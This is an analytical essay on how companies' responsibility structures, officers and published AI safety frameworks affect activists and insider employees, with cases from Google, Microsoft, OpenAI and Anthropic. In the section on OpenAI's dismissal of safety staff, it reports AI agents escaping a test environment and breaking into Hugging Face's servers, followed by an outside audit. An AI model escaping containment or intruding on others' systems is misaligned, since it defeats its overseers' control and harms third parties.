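The best way to rule out selection is to study companies that did not choose their structure. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain levels of net worth, turnover or profit to have a responsibility committee. Companies just above and just below such a threshold should be much alike, so a difference in how they treat activists would probably come from the law. But the law also requires the companies above it to spend 2% of their profits on social projects, which could also affect how activists and managers deal with each other.

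A later amendment partly solves this problem. Since 2021, companies that have to spend no more than 5 million rupees have not needed a committee. Researchers could compare companies on either side of that threshold, since all of them must spend the money but only those above it must have a committee. But most of these companies are too small to interest activists.

Chu and colleagues' results on compulsory committees in India and South Africa cover companies' conduct but not their responses to activists, so the results can't settle whether compulsory committees lead to concessions.

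European law allows a similar test of the effect of reporting. A 2014 directive required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to publish information on social and environmental matters, starting with the 2017 financial year. Researchers could compare companies that had to begin reporting with companies that already did. European shareholders file few proposals of the American kind, so researchers would have to measure the outcome from investors' private records. The records Bauer and colleagues used run to 2020, so they cover the first years of compulsory reporting. A similar test is unlikely to be possible in the United States soon, because the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw the agency's own requirements.

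Where adoption is voluntary, researchers can compare companies that adopted at different times. For example, they could compare companies that created a committee in 2001 with companies that did so in 2007, using only the years before 2007. Both groups eventually chose a committee, so they are probably more alike than adopters and companies that never adopt. If their scores moved together until 2001 and then separated, that would be stronger evidence that the committee caused the difference. Another change in 2001, such as the arrival of a new chief executive, could still explain it, but researchers can check for that. McDonnell and colleagues' data cover 17 years and would support such a comparison.

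Unexpected departures could test whether responsibility officers lead companies to make concessions. If an officer dies or falls seriously ill, the company loses the officer without having chosen to change its policy. If it then made fewer concessions while the post was empty, that would suggest the officer had been contributing to them. Resignations are less useful because officers may resign when their managers have already lost interest in the work. Suitable cases are rare, so researchers would need records from many companies.

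The SEC's retreat might offer a useful test, because it affected companies with and without a committee on the same day and none of them had chosen it. Researchers could check whether exclusions of proposals then fell at companies with a committee relative to companies without one, allowing for who had filed the proposals. This would not remove selection, because companies with committees may also have more conciliatory managers. But it would show whether those companies still treat activists differently when the regulator no longer judges their reasons for refusing a vote.

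## How much authority responsibility and safety officers have

A responsibility structure can cause concessions only if someone in it can change what the company does. Board committees meet only a few times a year, so activists often deal with a designated officer, such as a chief sustainability officer or an AI developer's head of safety. The 2015 study did not cover officers. Other research on them is mostly about whether companies that have one behave better, rather than whether those companies concede more to activists.

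### What an officer needs

Suppose campaigners find that an AI developer's next model helps people break into computer systems, and they ask the company to delay it. The head of safety may agree with them, but needs five things to turn their request into a decision:

1. Access to the chief executive. Without it, other managers can water down the request or never pass it on.
2. A budget. Someone has to check the complaint and fix the problem.
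3. Information. The officer has to see the company's own test results, including the embarrassing ones.
4. A right to delay or veto. An officer who can only advise will often lose to a launch date.
5. Protection from dismissal. An officer who could lose the job for using a veto will probably save it for extreme cases.

Some sources of authority can make up for the lack of others. A chief executive who trusts the officer may delay a product on the officer's advice alone. But the officer may lose that trust if the chief executive is replaced or a delay is very expensive, and activists need the officer's help most when their demand is expensive.

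US affirmative action rules required some of the same things. Federal contractors had to put someone in charge who had the "authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to make the programme work, according to *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006). That wording covers access and budget, and perhaps a veto, but not protection from dismissal.

### Sustainability officers and company conduct

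DuPont is thought to have been the first listed US company to appoint a chief sustainability officer, in 2004. By 2014, 90 companies in the S&P 500 had one.

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. They argue that a chief sustainability officer influences a company mainly by directing other executives' attention to social issues, and that executives pay more attention to bad news than to good. By this reasoning, an officer would do more to stop harmful conduct than to start good works.

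In a study of 442 companies, those with a chief sustainability officer scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities, such as investing to cut carbon emissions, and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones, such as pollution, according to *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. The units come from standardised ratings of how companies treat communities, employees and the environment, among other things. They are hard to translate into tonnes of carbon or numbers of injuries, so the gap between the two effects is more informative than the size of either.

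If executives react more to bad news, activists who bring an officer evidence of harm should get further than those who propose a new programme. Fu and colleagues did not test this. A company may also appoint an officer because it has already decided to clean up.

In both accounts of the research, officers did more to reduce irresponsible conduct where the board also had a sustainability committee, but the accounts differ on responsible conduct. According to the article's abstract, a committee strengthened the officer's effect there too. According to INSEAD Knowledge, it weakened that effect, perhaps because directors and officers had different ideas about what counted as doing good and competed for money. A company that has both structures may therefore be more receptive to demands that it stop harmful conduct than to proposals for new responsible initiatives.

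Among S&P 500 companies that had to report toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2006 and 2011, those with a sustainability officer polluted more than those without one, even after allowing for other differences between the companies. Companies with an officer had better environmental records only where regulation was strict.

Heavy polluters may simply have more reason to appoint an officer. But the exception for strict regulation also suggests that officers have more power when they can warn colleagues about a fine than when they can only appeal to the company's values. Activists might strengthen an officer's argument in the same way by threatening a boycott, although a boycott is less certain than a fine and a company can hope to outlast it.

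### Putting someone in charge compared with training everyone

Some of the best evidence that making someone responsible helps comes from diversity programmes. Kalev and colleagues combined the annual workforce reports that 708 private US workplaces sent to the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of the diversity measures each workplace had adopted. They estimated how the make-up of management changed after a workplace adopted each measure, allowing for permanent differences between workplaces and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

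The table gives each group's average share of managers when workplaces adopted a measure, followed by the estimated share with the measure in place.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% to 26.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Diversity training | 19.4% to 19.4% | 1.7% to 1.6% | 2.2% to 2.3% |

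All three groups made gains after companies set up committees and after they appointed full-time staff. The only statistically significant change after training was a small fall for black women. The gains for black managers were large in percentage terms but tiny in absolute terms, and the data can't show whether anyone rose above the lower ranks of management.

In workplaces with a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan, diversity training was more likely to be followed by an increase in the share of white women. Kalev and colleagues think this is because a goal tends to lose out to production quotas and financial targets when everyone shares responsibility for it, whereas a specific person or group responsible for it keeps checking on progress. Decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan describe it, depends on the absence of such checks.

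Selection is less of a worry in Kalev and colleagues' study than in the 2015 study of receptivity. They repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given measure at some point, and got similar results. They also found little sign that an event two or three years earlier, such as a threatened lawsuit, had caused both the new measure and the change in management. Neither check rules out selection entirely, but together they make it hard to argue that the adopters were just a different kind of employer.

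Full-time staff did not clearly do better than committees. Unlike the board committees in the 2015 study, these committees were made up of employees from different departments and levels. Their members could presumably carry out what they agreed in their own departments, while a specialist, even one with an impressive title, may have to ask those departments to make any change.

The share of white women and black men in management also rose after federal officials reviewed a contractor's compliance. Together with the emissions figures, this suggests that officers achieve more when someone outside the company can punish it for ignoring them.

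These findings are about companies' conduct, as measured by ratings, toxic emissions and the make-up of management, not their responses to activists' demands. Improvement on these measures does not necessarily mean that a company is more willing to meet campaigners or make promises to them, and a company could do both without improving its conduct.

### How an officer's place in the company changes

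Miller and Serafeim (2014), in *Chief Sustainability Officers*, studied how the chief sustainability officer's job develops as a company takes sustainability more seriously. Gerdeman (2014), in *Who Is the Chief Sustainability Officer?*, reports that they surveyed 66 people with that title or similar duties in 27 industries. At first a company mostly complies with regulations and usually has no chief sustainability officer. Later it looks for savings, for example by using less energy, and appoints an officer who works with the chief executive and runs most of the sustainability programme. A few companies go on to build sustainability into their main business.

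The officer's authority grows from one stage to the next, but in the last stage the officer also hands many decisions to other departments and holds them to account for the results. Gerdeman lists Nike among the companies that had reached this stage. The officer of a very committed company may therefore be the wrong person for activists to ask. A campaign about overtime in shoe factories may need to reach the people who set delivery dates, and the officer can at best introduce activists to them and apply some pressure. Miller and Serafeim relied on what officers said about their own jobs, and they compared different companies instead of following the same ones over time.

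Weinreb Group, a recruitment firm that places chief sustainability officers, surveyed 69 of them at listed companies for *The 2026 Chief Sustainability Officer Report* (2026). The share reporting to the chief executive had fallen from 33% to 14% since January 2025, and more of them now reported to the legal department. The number of officers had also dropped from 216 to 193, the first fall since the firm began counting.

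On the five-point checklist, these officers have lost access but mostly kept their budgets, which four in five said had stayed the same or grown. Most (55%) called the ability to influence people without having authority over them essential to success, which suggests that many lack a veto.

Weinreb Group thinks chief executives set up the sustainability function and then hand it over once it is running well. This fits Miller and Serafeim's last stage, and 42% of the officers said more people outside their team were working on sustainability. But a company that had lost interest would also move the officer down a level. Weinreb Group recruits sustainability officers, so it has a reason to prefer the favorable explanation, and only 36% of the officers it counted took the survey.

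Even officers who sit among the top executives may have little power. Three-quarters of US sustainability officers belonged to their company's executive leadership team in 2023, according to Stanford's business school. David Larcker, a professor there, still wondered whether the job was "a little bit of window dressing".

### Responsible-AI staff before the current safety posts

Technology companies had staff working on the social effects of AI before most of them published safety frameworks. Bogdana Rakova and three co-authors interviewed people in these jobs for a 2021 study. Many said their employers were reactive, acting when the press, customers or regulators pushed them. These staff had reason to welcome outside criticism, because it gave them a chance to raise problems they already knew about.

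In a 2023 study, Sanna Ali and three co-authors found that the staff they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express ethical problems in the numbers that managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Raising a problem was also a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. On the checklist's terms, the staff lacked a veto and protection, and each reorganisation could also take away their information and access.

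Both sets of interviews took place before the current safety roles existed, and many interviewees worked on issues such as fairness rather than catastrophic risks. But the problems they described don't depend much on which issue a person works on.

### The formal powers of AI safety executives

In July 2026, OpenAI moved its head of safety systems further from the chief executive, at least on paper. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke was leaving the post after two years. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new role as vice president of research and safety. OpenAI had put safety under a research leader for the second time in under two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic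 risks, though OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

A reasonable argument for the merger is that safety staff who work closely with researchers may hear about a problem months before release, while it is still easy to fix. But the executive who settles disputes between safety and research is now responsible for both. The arrangement probably gives the head of safety better information but less independence.

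Anthropic gave its responsible scaling officer stronger formal powers in the version of its safety framework that took effect in October 2024. The table compares the two posts. The entries on OpenAI's decision-making come from the framework it published in April 2025.

| What the officer needs | OpenAI's head of safety systems, from July 2026 | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, October 2024 |
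|---|---|---|
| Access to the chief executive | Indirect, through the vice president of research and safety | Direct, since the two make the main safety decisions together |
| Budget | The framework sets none for the post | Oversees whether the policy has enough resources, with no fixed sum |
| Information | The job has included tests for dangerous capabilities | Sees assessments of capabilities and safeguards, and receives staff reports of possible breaches |
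| Right to delay or veto | None in the framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate | Approves relevant decisions to train or release a model |
| Protection from dismissal | None in the framework | None in the policy |

Anthropic's officer had something close to a veto, though the policy did not specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. The officer's influence also depended on who held the post. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, was a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, and would have been much harder to ignore than an ordinary employee. A successor without that standing would have the same powers on paper but probably less influence. Kaplan also helped lead the research that the officer was supposed to restrain, so Anthropic had given one person both safety and research duties, much as OpenAI later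 did. Anthropic has revised its policy since, and the officer's powers may have changed.

In February 2025, three other developers published frameworks that gave no single safety officer this kind of power. Google DeepMind's framework had internal councils review the company's plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Meta's framework left the decision on release to a leadership team. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, but its framework gave the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates.

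A group can be harder to pressure or replace than one person, which is an argument for councils. But if outsiders don't know who sits on an internal council or how its members voted, they can't hold anyone in particular responsible. With a board committee, critics can blame the named directors.

### Ally or gatekeeper

Some officers are probably activists' best allies inside a company, like the internal "champions" that Brayden King described to Kellogg Insight. They can tell activists which department makes the decision and what evidence would persuade it. A campaign can also help these officers get funding, because their requests are harder to refuse when people outside the company are asking for the same thing.

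Other officers keep activists away from the people who decide. Taylor and Eccles, in *The Evolving Role of Chief Sustainability Officers*, write that these officers used to act "like stealth PR executives", telling an appealing story and protecting the company's reputation while others set its strategy. They think some officers have since moved on to issues that matter to the business. Where the old arrangement remains, a campaigner who asks to see the chief executive gets a meeting with the officer instead, and the company can truthfully say it is talking to its critics. The move into legal departments could make this worse, since lawyers have good reason to worry about what the company admits.

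An officer's sympathies may matter less than the five points on the checklist. A sympathetic officer with no access and no veto can still persuade activists to hold off while the company considers their request, and may sincerely believe the company will consider it. Such an officer could delay a campaign longer than a hostile one, because activists would soon stop talking to a hostile officer.

Researchers could check whether officers are more often allies or gatekeepers by following individual requests. Requests that go through allies should reach the chief executive sooner and win more concessions than similar requests sent elsewhere in the company, while those that go through gatekeepers should lead to more meetings and fewer decisions. Companies keep most of these records private, but campaign groups could use their own letters and meeting notes to compare how long they waited and what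 they got.

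## How employees use formal structures to press their employers

Employees who don't hold a corporate responsibility job can still use their company's responsibility structures. Researchers use the term "insider activists" for people who press their own employer for social change. Insider activists rarely have authority over the decision they want to change, and they depend on the company for their pay, so they need a way to raise the matter that doesn't look disloyal.

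An engineer at an AI developer might learn that the company is about to release a model without running one of the tests in its safety framework. Because the framework exists, the engineer can ask whether the company has followed its own policy, which is an ordinary question at work, instead of just offering a junior employee's opinion about a launch date. If a safety committee expects regular reports, someone has to collect the test results, and the engineer has somewhere to report the missing one. The engineer can also quote the framework to managers, who then have to explain why the company published a promise it isn't keeping.

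But managers can agree that the test matters and still schedule it for after the release. If a journalist or a campaign group starts asking about it, managers have a reason to deal with it now, and the engineer can present the request as a way to protect the company. This outside pressure can add urgency that employees often can't create themselves, and employees can help outsiders, who often don't know exactly what to ask for.

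### Research on insider activists

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully gave the best-known description of these employees in 1995. They called them tempered radicals, people committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its culture. Tempered radicals tend to look for small wins, such as a change to one hiring practice, and learn to describe their cause in the organisation's own language. Meyerson and Scully thought employees could also be co-opted this way. Someone who waits until after the next promotion to speak up may no longer want to by then. Meyerson and Scully's essay draws on conversations and their own experience as feminists in business schools, so it describes how insiders behave but does not measure how often they succeed.

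Nicole Raeburn's 2004 book on lesbian and gay employees has more evidence of success. Raeburn surveyed nearly 100 large US companies, some with gay employee groups and some without, and interviewed activists and personnel executives. Most of the Fortune 1000 companies that extended health insurance and other benefits to employees' same-sex partners did so only after a group of employees pressed for it. Groups often began by asking the company to add sexual orientation to its non-discrimination policy. Once the company had done so, the group could argue that paying married employees more in benefits broke the policy.

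McDonnell and colleagues propose a similar process for reports and committees, in which one concession makes the next harder to refuse. But selection is a problem here too, because Briscoe and colleagues found that such groups were more likely to form under liberal chief executives, who may also have been more willing to grant the benefits.

Lisa Buchter's 2021 study followed gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender activists in large French companies whose diversity policies barely mentioned them, if at all. Outside campaign groups supplied ready-made practices, which the activists took to their managers. According to Schifeling and Soderstrom's summary of the study in *Advancing Reform*, if managers refused a practice or colleagues responded with bigotry, the activists pointed out that this contradicted the company's claim to support equality.

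This tactic is especially useful against decoupling, in which a company keeps a policy but does not act on it. A company can do this for years if nobody proposes anything specific, because it can always say it is still working out the details. Once an employee offers a finished training course, managers have to use it or turn it down. The study is qualitative, so it shows how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds.

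Schifeling and Soderstrom studied activists whom a campaign group placed inside organisations. The Environmental Defense Fund sends graduate students to work on energy projects at companies, universities and public bodies, and gives them technical and tactical advice during the placement. The programme ran more than 764 projects at 394 organisations between 2008 and 2016. Using surveys, interviews and records, the researchers looked for combinations of conditions that were associated with students creating new solutions, rather than estimating each condition's average effect.

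The students did best where an organisation supported the work but had not yet settled its ideas about the problem. For example, a proposal to cut the emissions from customers' use of a company's products makes sense only to managers who already know the subject, but managers who know it well may insist on established methods. Help from the Environmental Defense Fund mattered most in organisations that had done either very little or a great deal on climate change.

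But a new solution is only a proposal until someone carries it out. Every organisation in the study had also volunteered to host a student, so the study can't show how insiders fare against an employer that doesn't want to hear from them, as in most of the disputes at technology companies.

### Google's AI principles

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to publish and enforce a policy against building "warfare technology". The letter cited the company's old motto, "Don't be evil". In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and also surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with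 armed forces in other areas.

Google's employees won this concession by invoking the company's motto, with the help of a great deal of press coverage. Google had no formal policy on AI at the time, so insiders don't always need a responsibility structure to succeed. The employees also asked for such a structure, whereas none of the shareholders in the 2015 study proposed a committee.

The principles gave later employees something firmer to cite. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter in which they argued that military contracts went against the principles. Time magazine reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google revised the principles and dropped the list of things it would not build. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles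 of international law and human rights". Employees would find it much harder to challenge a particular contract with this wording.

No company in the 2015 study gave up a report or committee, and Google still has AI principles. A count of structures would therefore show no change in 2025, even though employees had lost the part of those principles most useful to them.

### Microsoft's human-rights commitments

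At Microsoft, a group of employees called No Azure for Apartheid has campaigned since 2024 against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. The group argued that the contracts conflicted with the company's published human rights commitments. In May 2025 Microsoft answered that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

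That August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered another review, and seven weeks after the article it cut the unit off from some storage and AI services, while the military's other contracts continued. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence to support parts of the reporting, and cited the company's rule against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

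Employees had been making the broader demand for more than a year before the Guardian's article, so the commitments alone weren't enough. But they probably affected what happened next, because Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance and, once the evidence was public, would have had to enforce it or explain why not. The Guardian relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft, so some insiders seem to have achieved more by going around the formal channels than by using them.

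In November 2025 Microsoft added a channel through which employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. It also promised closer checks before signing contracts that raise human-rights questions. This resembles the cycle McDonnell and colleagues describe, in which one campaign leads to a structure that the next can use. Whether the channel makes Microsoft more receptive depends on who reads the reports and whether they can stop a contract.

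Microsoft fired two of the campaigners in October 2024 after they held a vigil at its headquarters, and others in 2025 after protests that included a sit-in at Smith's office. One of those fired, Ibtihal Aboussad, had interrupted a speech at the company's 50th anniversary event and then emailed colleagues, pointing out that Microsoft's human rights statement forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a human-rights concern. Microsoft treated the interruption as misconduct. Such a promise protects employees who raise concerns but not every way of raising them, and the company decides whether it is punishing the concern or how it was raised.

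### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

The people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had dealt with outsiders as part of their work. In July, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI let outside researchers examine its internal records of the incident. They came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was their technical contact.

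Other critics also used the audit. METR published its findings in late August, and a letter to OpenAI dated September 9, posted by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), drew on them. The letter also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and allowed the auditors only one week of data.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang (cited in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership, and each gave their own account on social media. The table draws on those accounts as Forlini and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report them.

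| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee was given | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face incident | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

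Korbak said that nobody told him which messages were the problem or put anything in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

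OpenAI says an investigation found that the fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it called this "a significant breach of trust" and said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to allow that some of the alleged mishandling happened during that work.

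Later that month, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

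The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, and disappearing messages leave none. But staff who expect their employer to resent those conversations also have a reason to use them. The explanation Wang was given didn't involve METR, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing people for helping the auditors. Wang was also prominent for coining the term "pacing", which means slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. An open letter in July took up the idea, and 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI endorsed the letter, so calling for pacing did not in itself contradict the company's position.

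The firings could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three did, so colleagues who deal with outside auditors may not know which conversations are safe, and cautious ones will talk to auditors less. The three wrote that the firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They had an interest in saying so and were judging their former colleagues' state of mind from outside, but the effect they described is what one would expect.

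They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. The first did not happen. On November 16 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its safety work from inside. There is more support for the second fear. In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agreed that the access did not meet Altman's pledge. No public evidence shows that the firings caused the narrower terms, and a company might restrict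 auditors for its own security anyway.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Three weeks before the news of the firings, Jacob Coxon pressed the same companies without using a formal structure. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. He was not on a safety team. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen the posts within two days.

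Some of the people Coxon criticised agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026), and then published a plan to keep building. Sceptics could reasonably see this as absorption, because agreeing with a critic requires very little of a company.

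Legislators gave Coxon's warning more force. Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, invited him to testify at a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that three of the four companies agreed to attend after Menin's office warned it could compel them. The council was considering bills that would require outside checks on some AI systems and give whistleblowers a share of the fines companies pay. An employee using an internal channel could not have made rival companies answer questions in public.

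It is hard to say what Coxon won. Altman made his promise about outside evaluators on September 12, four days after the resignation and after a similar pledge by Anthropic, but METR's findings were also only two weeks old by then. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. Coxon's posts spread so widely partly because the incident had already alarmed people, and the public knew its scale partly through an audit that had relied on Korbak.

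### Whether a formal role protects an insider

Coxon could speak freely about the companies' conduct because he had already resigned, but he lost access to what they did next. Korbak kept his access for as long as he kept his job. Employees who stay can raise many concerns over several years and see whether the company acts on them, while a resignation usually has the most influence in its first few weeks.

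A formal role should protect an employee who stays, because the company has asked for the criticism and would look foolish punishing it. But the role also puts the employee at risk. Someone who works with auditors handles more confidential material than most colleagues, sends more of it outside the company and has to follow more rules. Managers who want to dismiss that person are therefore more likely to find a breach, and any real carelessness does more damage. From the dismissal alone, outsiders can't tell whether managers were looking for a pretext or the employee was careless.

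OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI. By his account, the leak it accused him of was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Seniority may not protect employees much. In February 2026 KFGO, a radio station, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it fired the executive for sex discrimination against a colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false".

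These cases are a poor sample because employees who raise a concern and quietly get an improvement seldom make the news. Researchers would need to compare how often companies investigate or fire employees who work with outside auditors and colleagues who have similar access to secrets but no contact with auditors.

Employees in some formal roles have legal protection that others lack. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the gravest safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably have had to rely on more general whistleblower law. The statute does not cover reports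 to private auditors, so an employee in Korbak's position would be better protected taking a concern to the attorney general than discussing it with the organisation the company had appointed him to help.

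## Published AI safety frameworks as grounds for outside claims

SB 53, the California statute that protects some safety staff from retaliation, also helps people outside the AI companies. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Activists were quoting these frameworks against the companies even before then, when a company that broke its promises risked little more than embarrassment.

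### How a promise becomes leverage

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to publish the results of its tests for biological weapons risks whenever it releases a model, then releases a model without publishing them. A campaign group can cite the promise and point out that the results are missing, and a journalist can check the claim in a few minutes without knowing any biology. The group can't punish the company directly, so it needs an audience that can, such as the press, a legislature, large customers or a court.

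An outside claim that a company has broken its published safety framework depends on a specific promise, conduct that outsiders can observe, and an audience that cares about the breach. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague for anyone to show that the company broke it. If the company keeps a model for its own use, outsiders have no release to compare with the promise. Customers who mainly want a better model may not care that a safety document is late.

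Some promises are also much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider needs to check it | Who controls that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a document at a certain time | The document, or its absence | Nobody, since anyone can look |
| To add safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability | Test results and an agreed reading of the threshold | The developer, which wrote the threshold and runs most of the tests |
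| To supervise models during internal testing | Internal records | The developer, unless someone leaks them or an investigator obtains them |

Outsiders therefore complain mostly about documents, even when they care more about the safeguards.

### What the frameworks contain and how they spread

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

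More companies signed later, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published its framework in August.

Most frameworks cover the same few dangers, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The safeguards are meant to prevent both theft of the model and misuse by customers. Developers also usually explain who makes the final decision, when they would stop work on a model, and how they may change the framework.

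OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies heavily on the company's own judgement. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI rates a model "high" for cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before releasing such a model, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An outsider could dispute what counts as reasonably well defended or as a sufficient reduction, but OpenAI decides both. The company also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

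### Google DeepMind's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a system card, which Google calls a model card. Critics said this broke the Seoul commitments and an earlier pledge to the White House. Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on April 16 and more detail at the end of the month.

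That did not satisfy PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In June its supporters held a mock trial of the company outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that the group organised. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside organisations that test each model and say when each test took place.

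Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It told Time magazine that several outside groups had tested the model, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but only after the release. This admission was useful to the critics, since a test after release can't inform the decision to release.

Google did not accept the parliamentarians' definition of deployment in its reply. It published a model card the same day it released its next major model that summer, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. But that was four weeks before the letter, so if outside pressure had any effect, the spring press coverage is a more likely cause. Google may instead have published the card because it regarded the later model as a finished product.

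The parliamentarians could embarrass Google, and they might one day have voted for a law, but they couldn't make the company answer.

### What SB 53 changed

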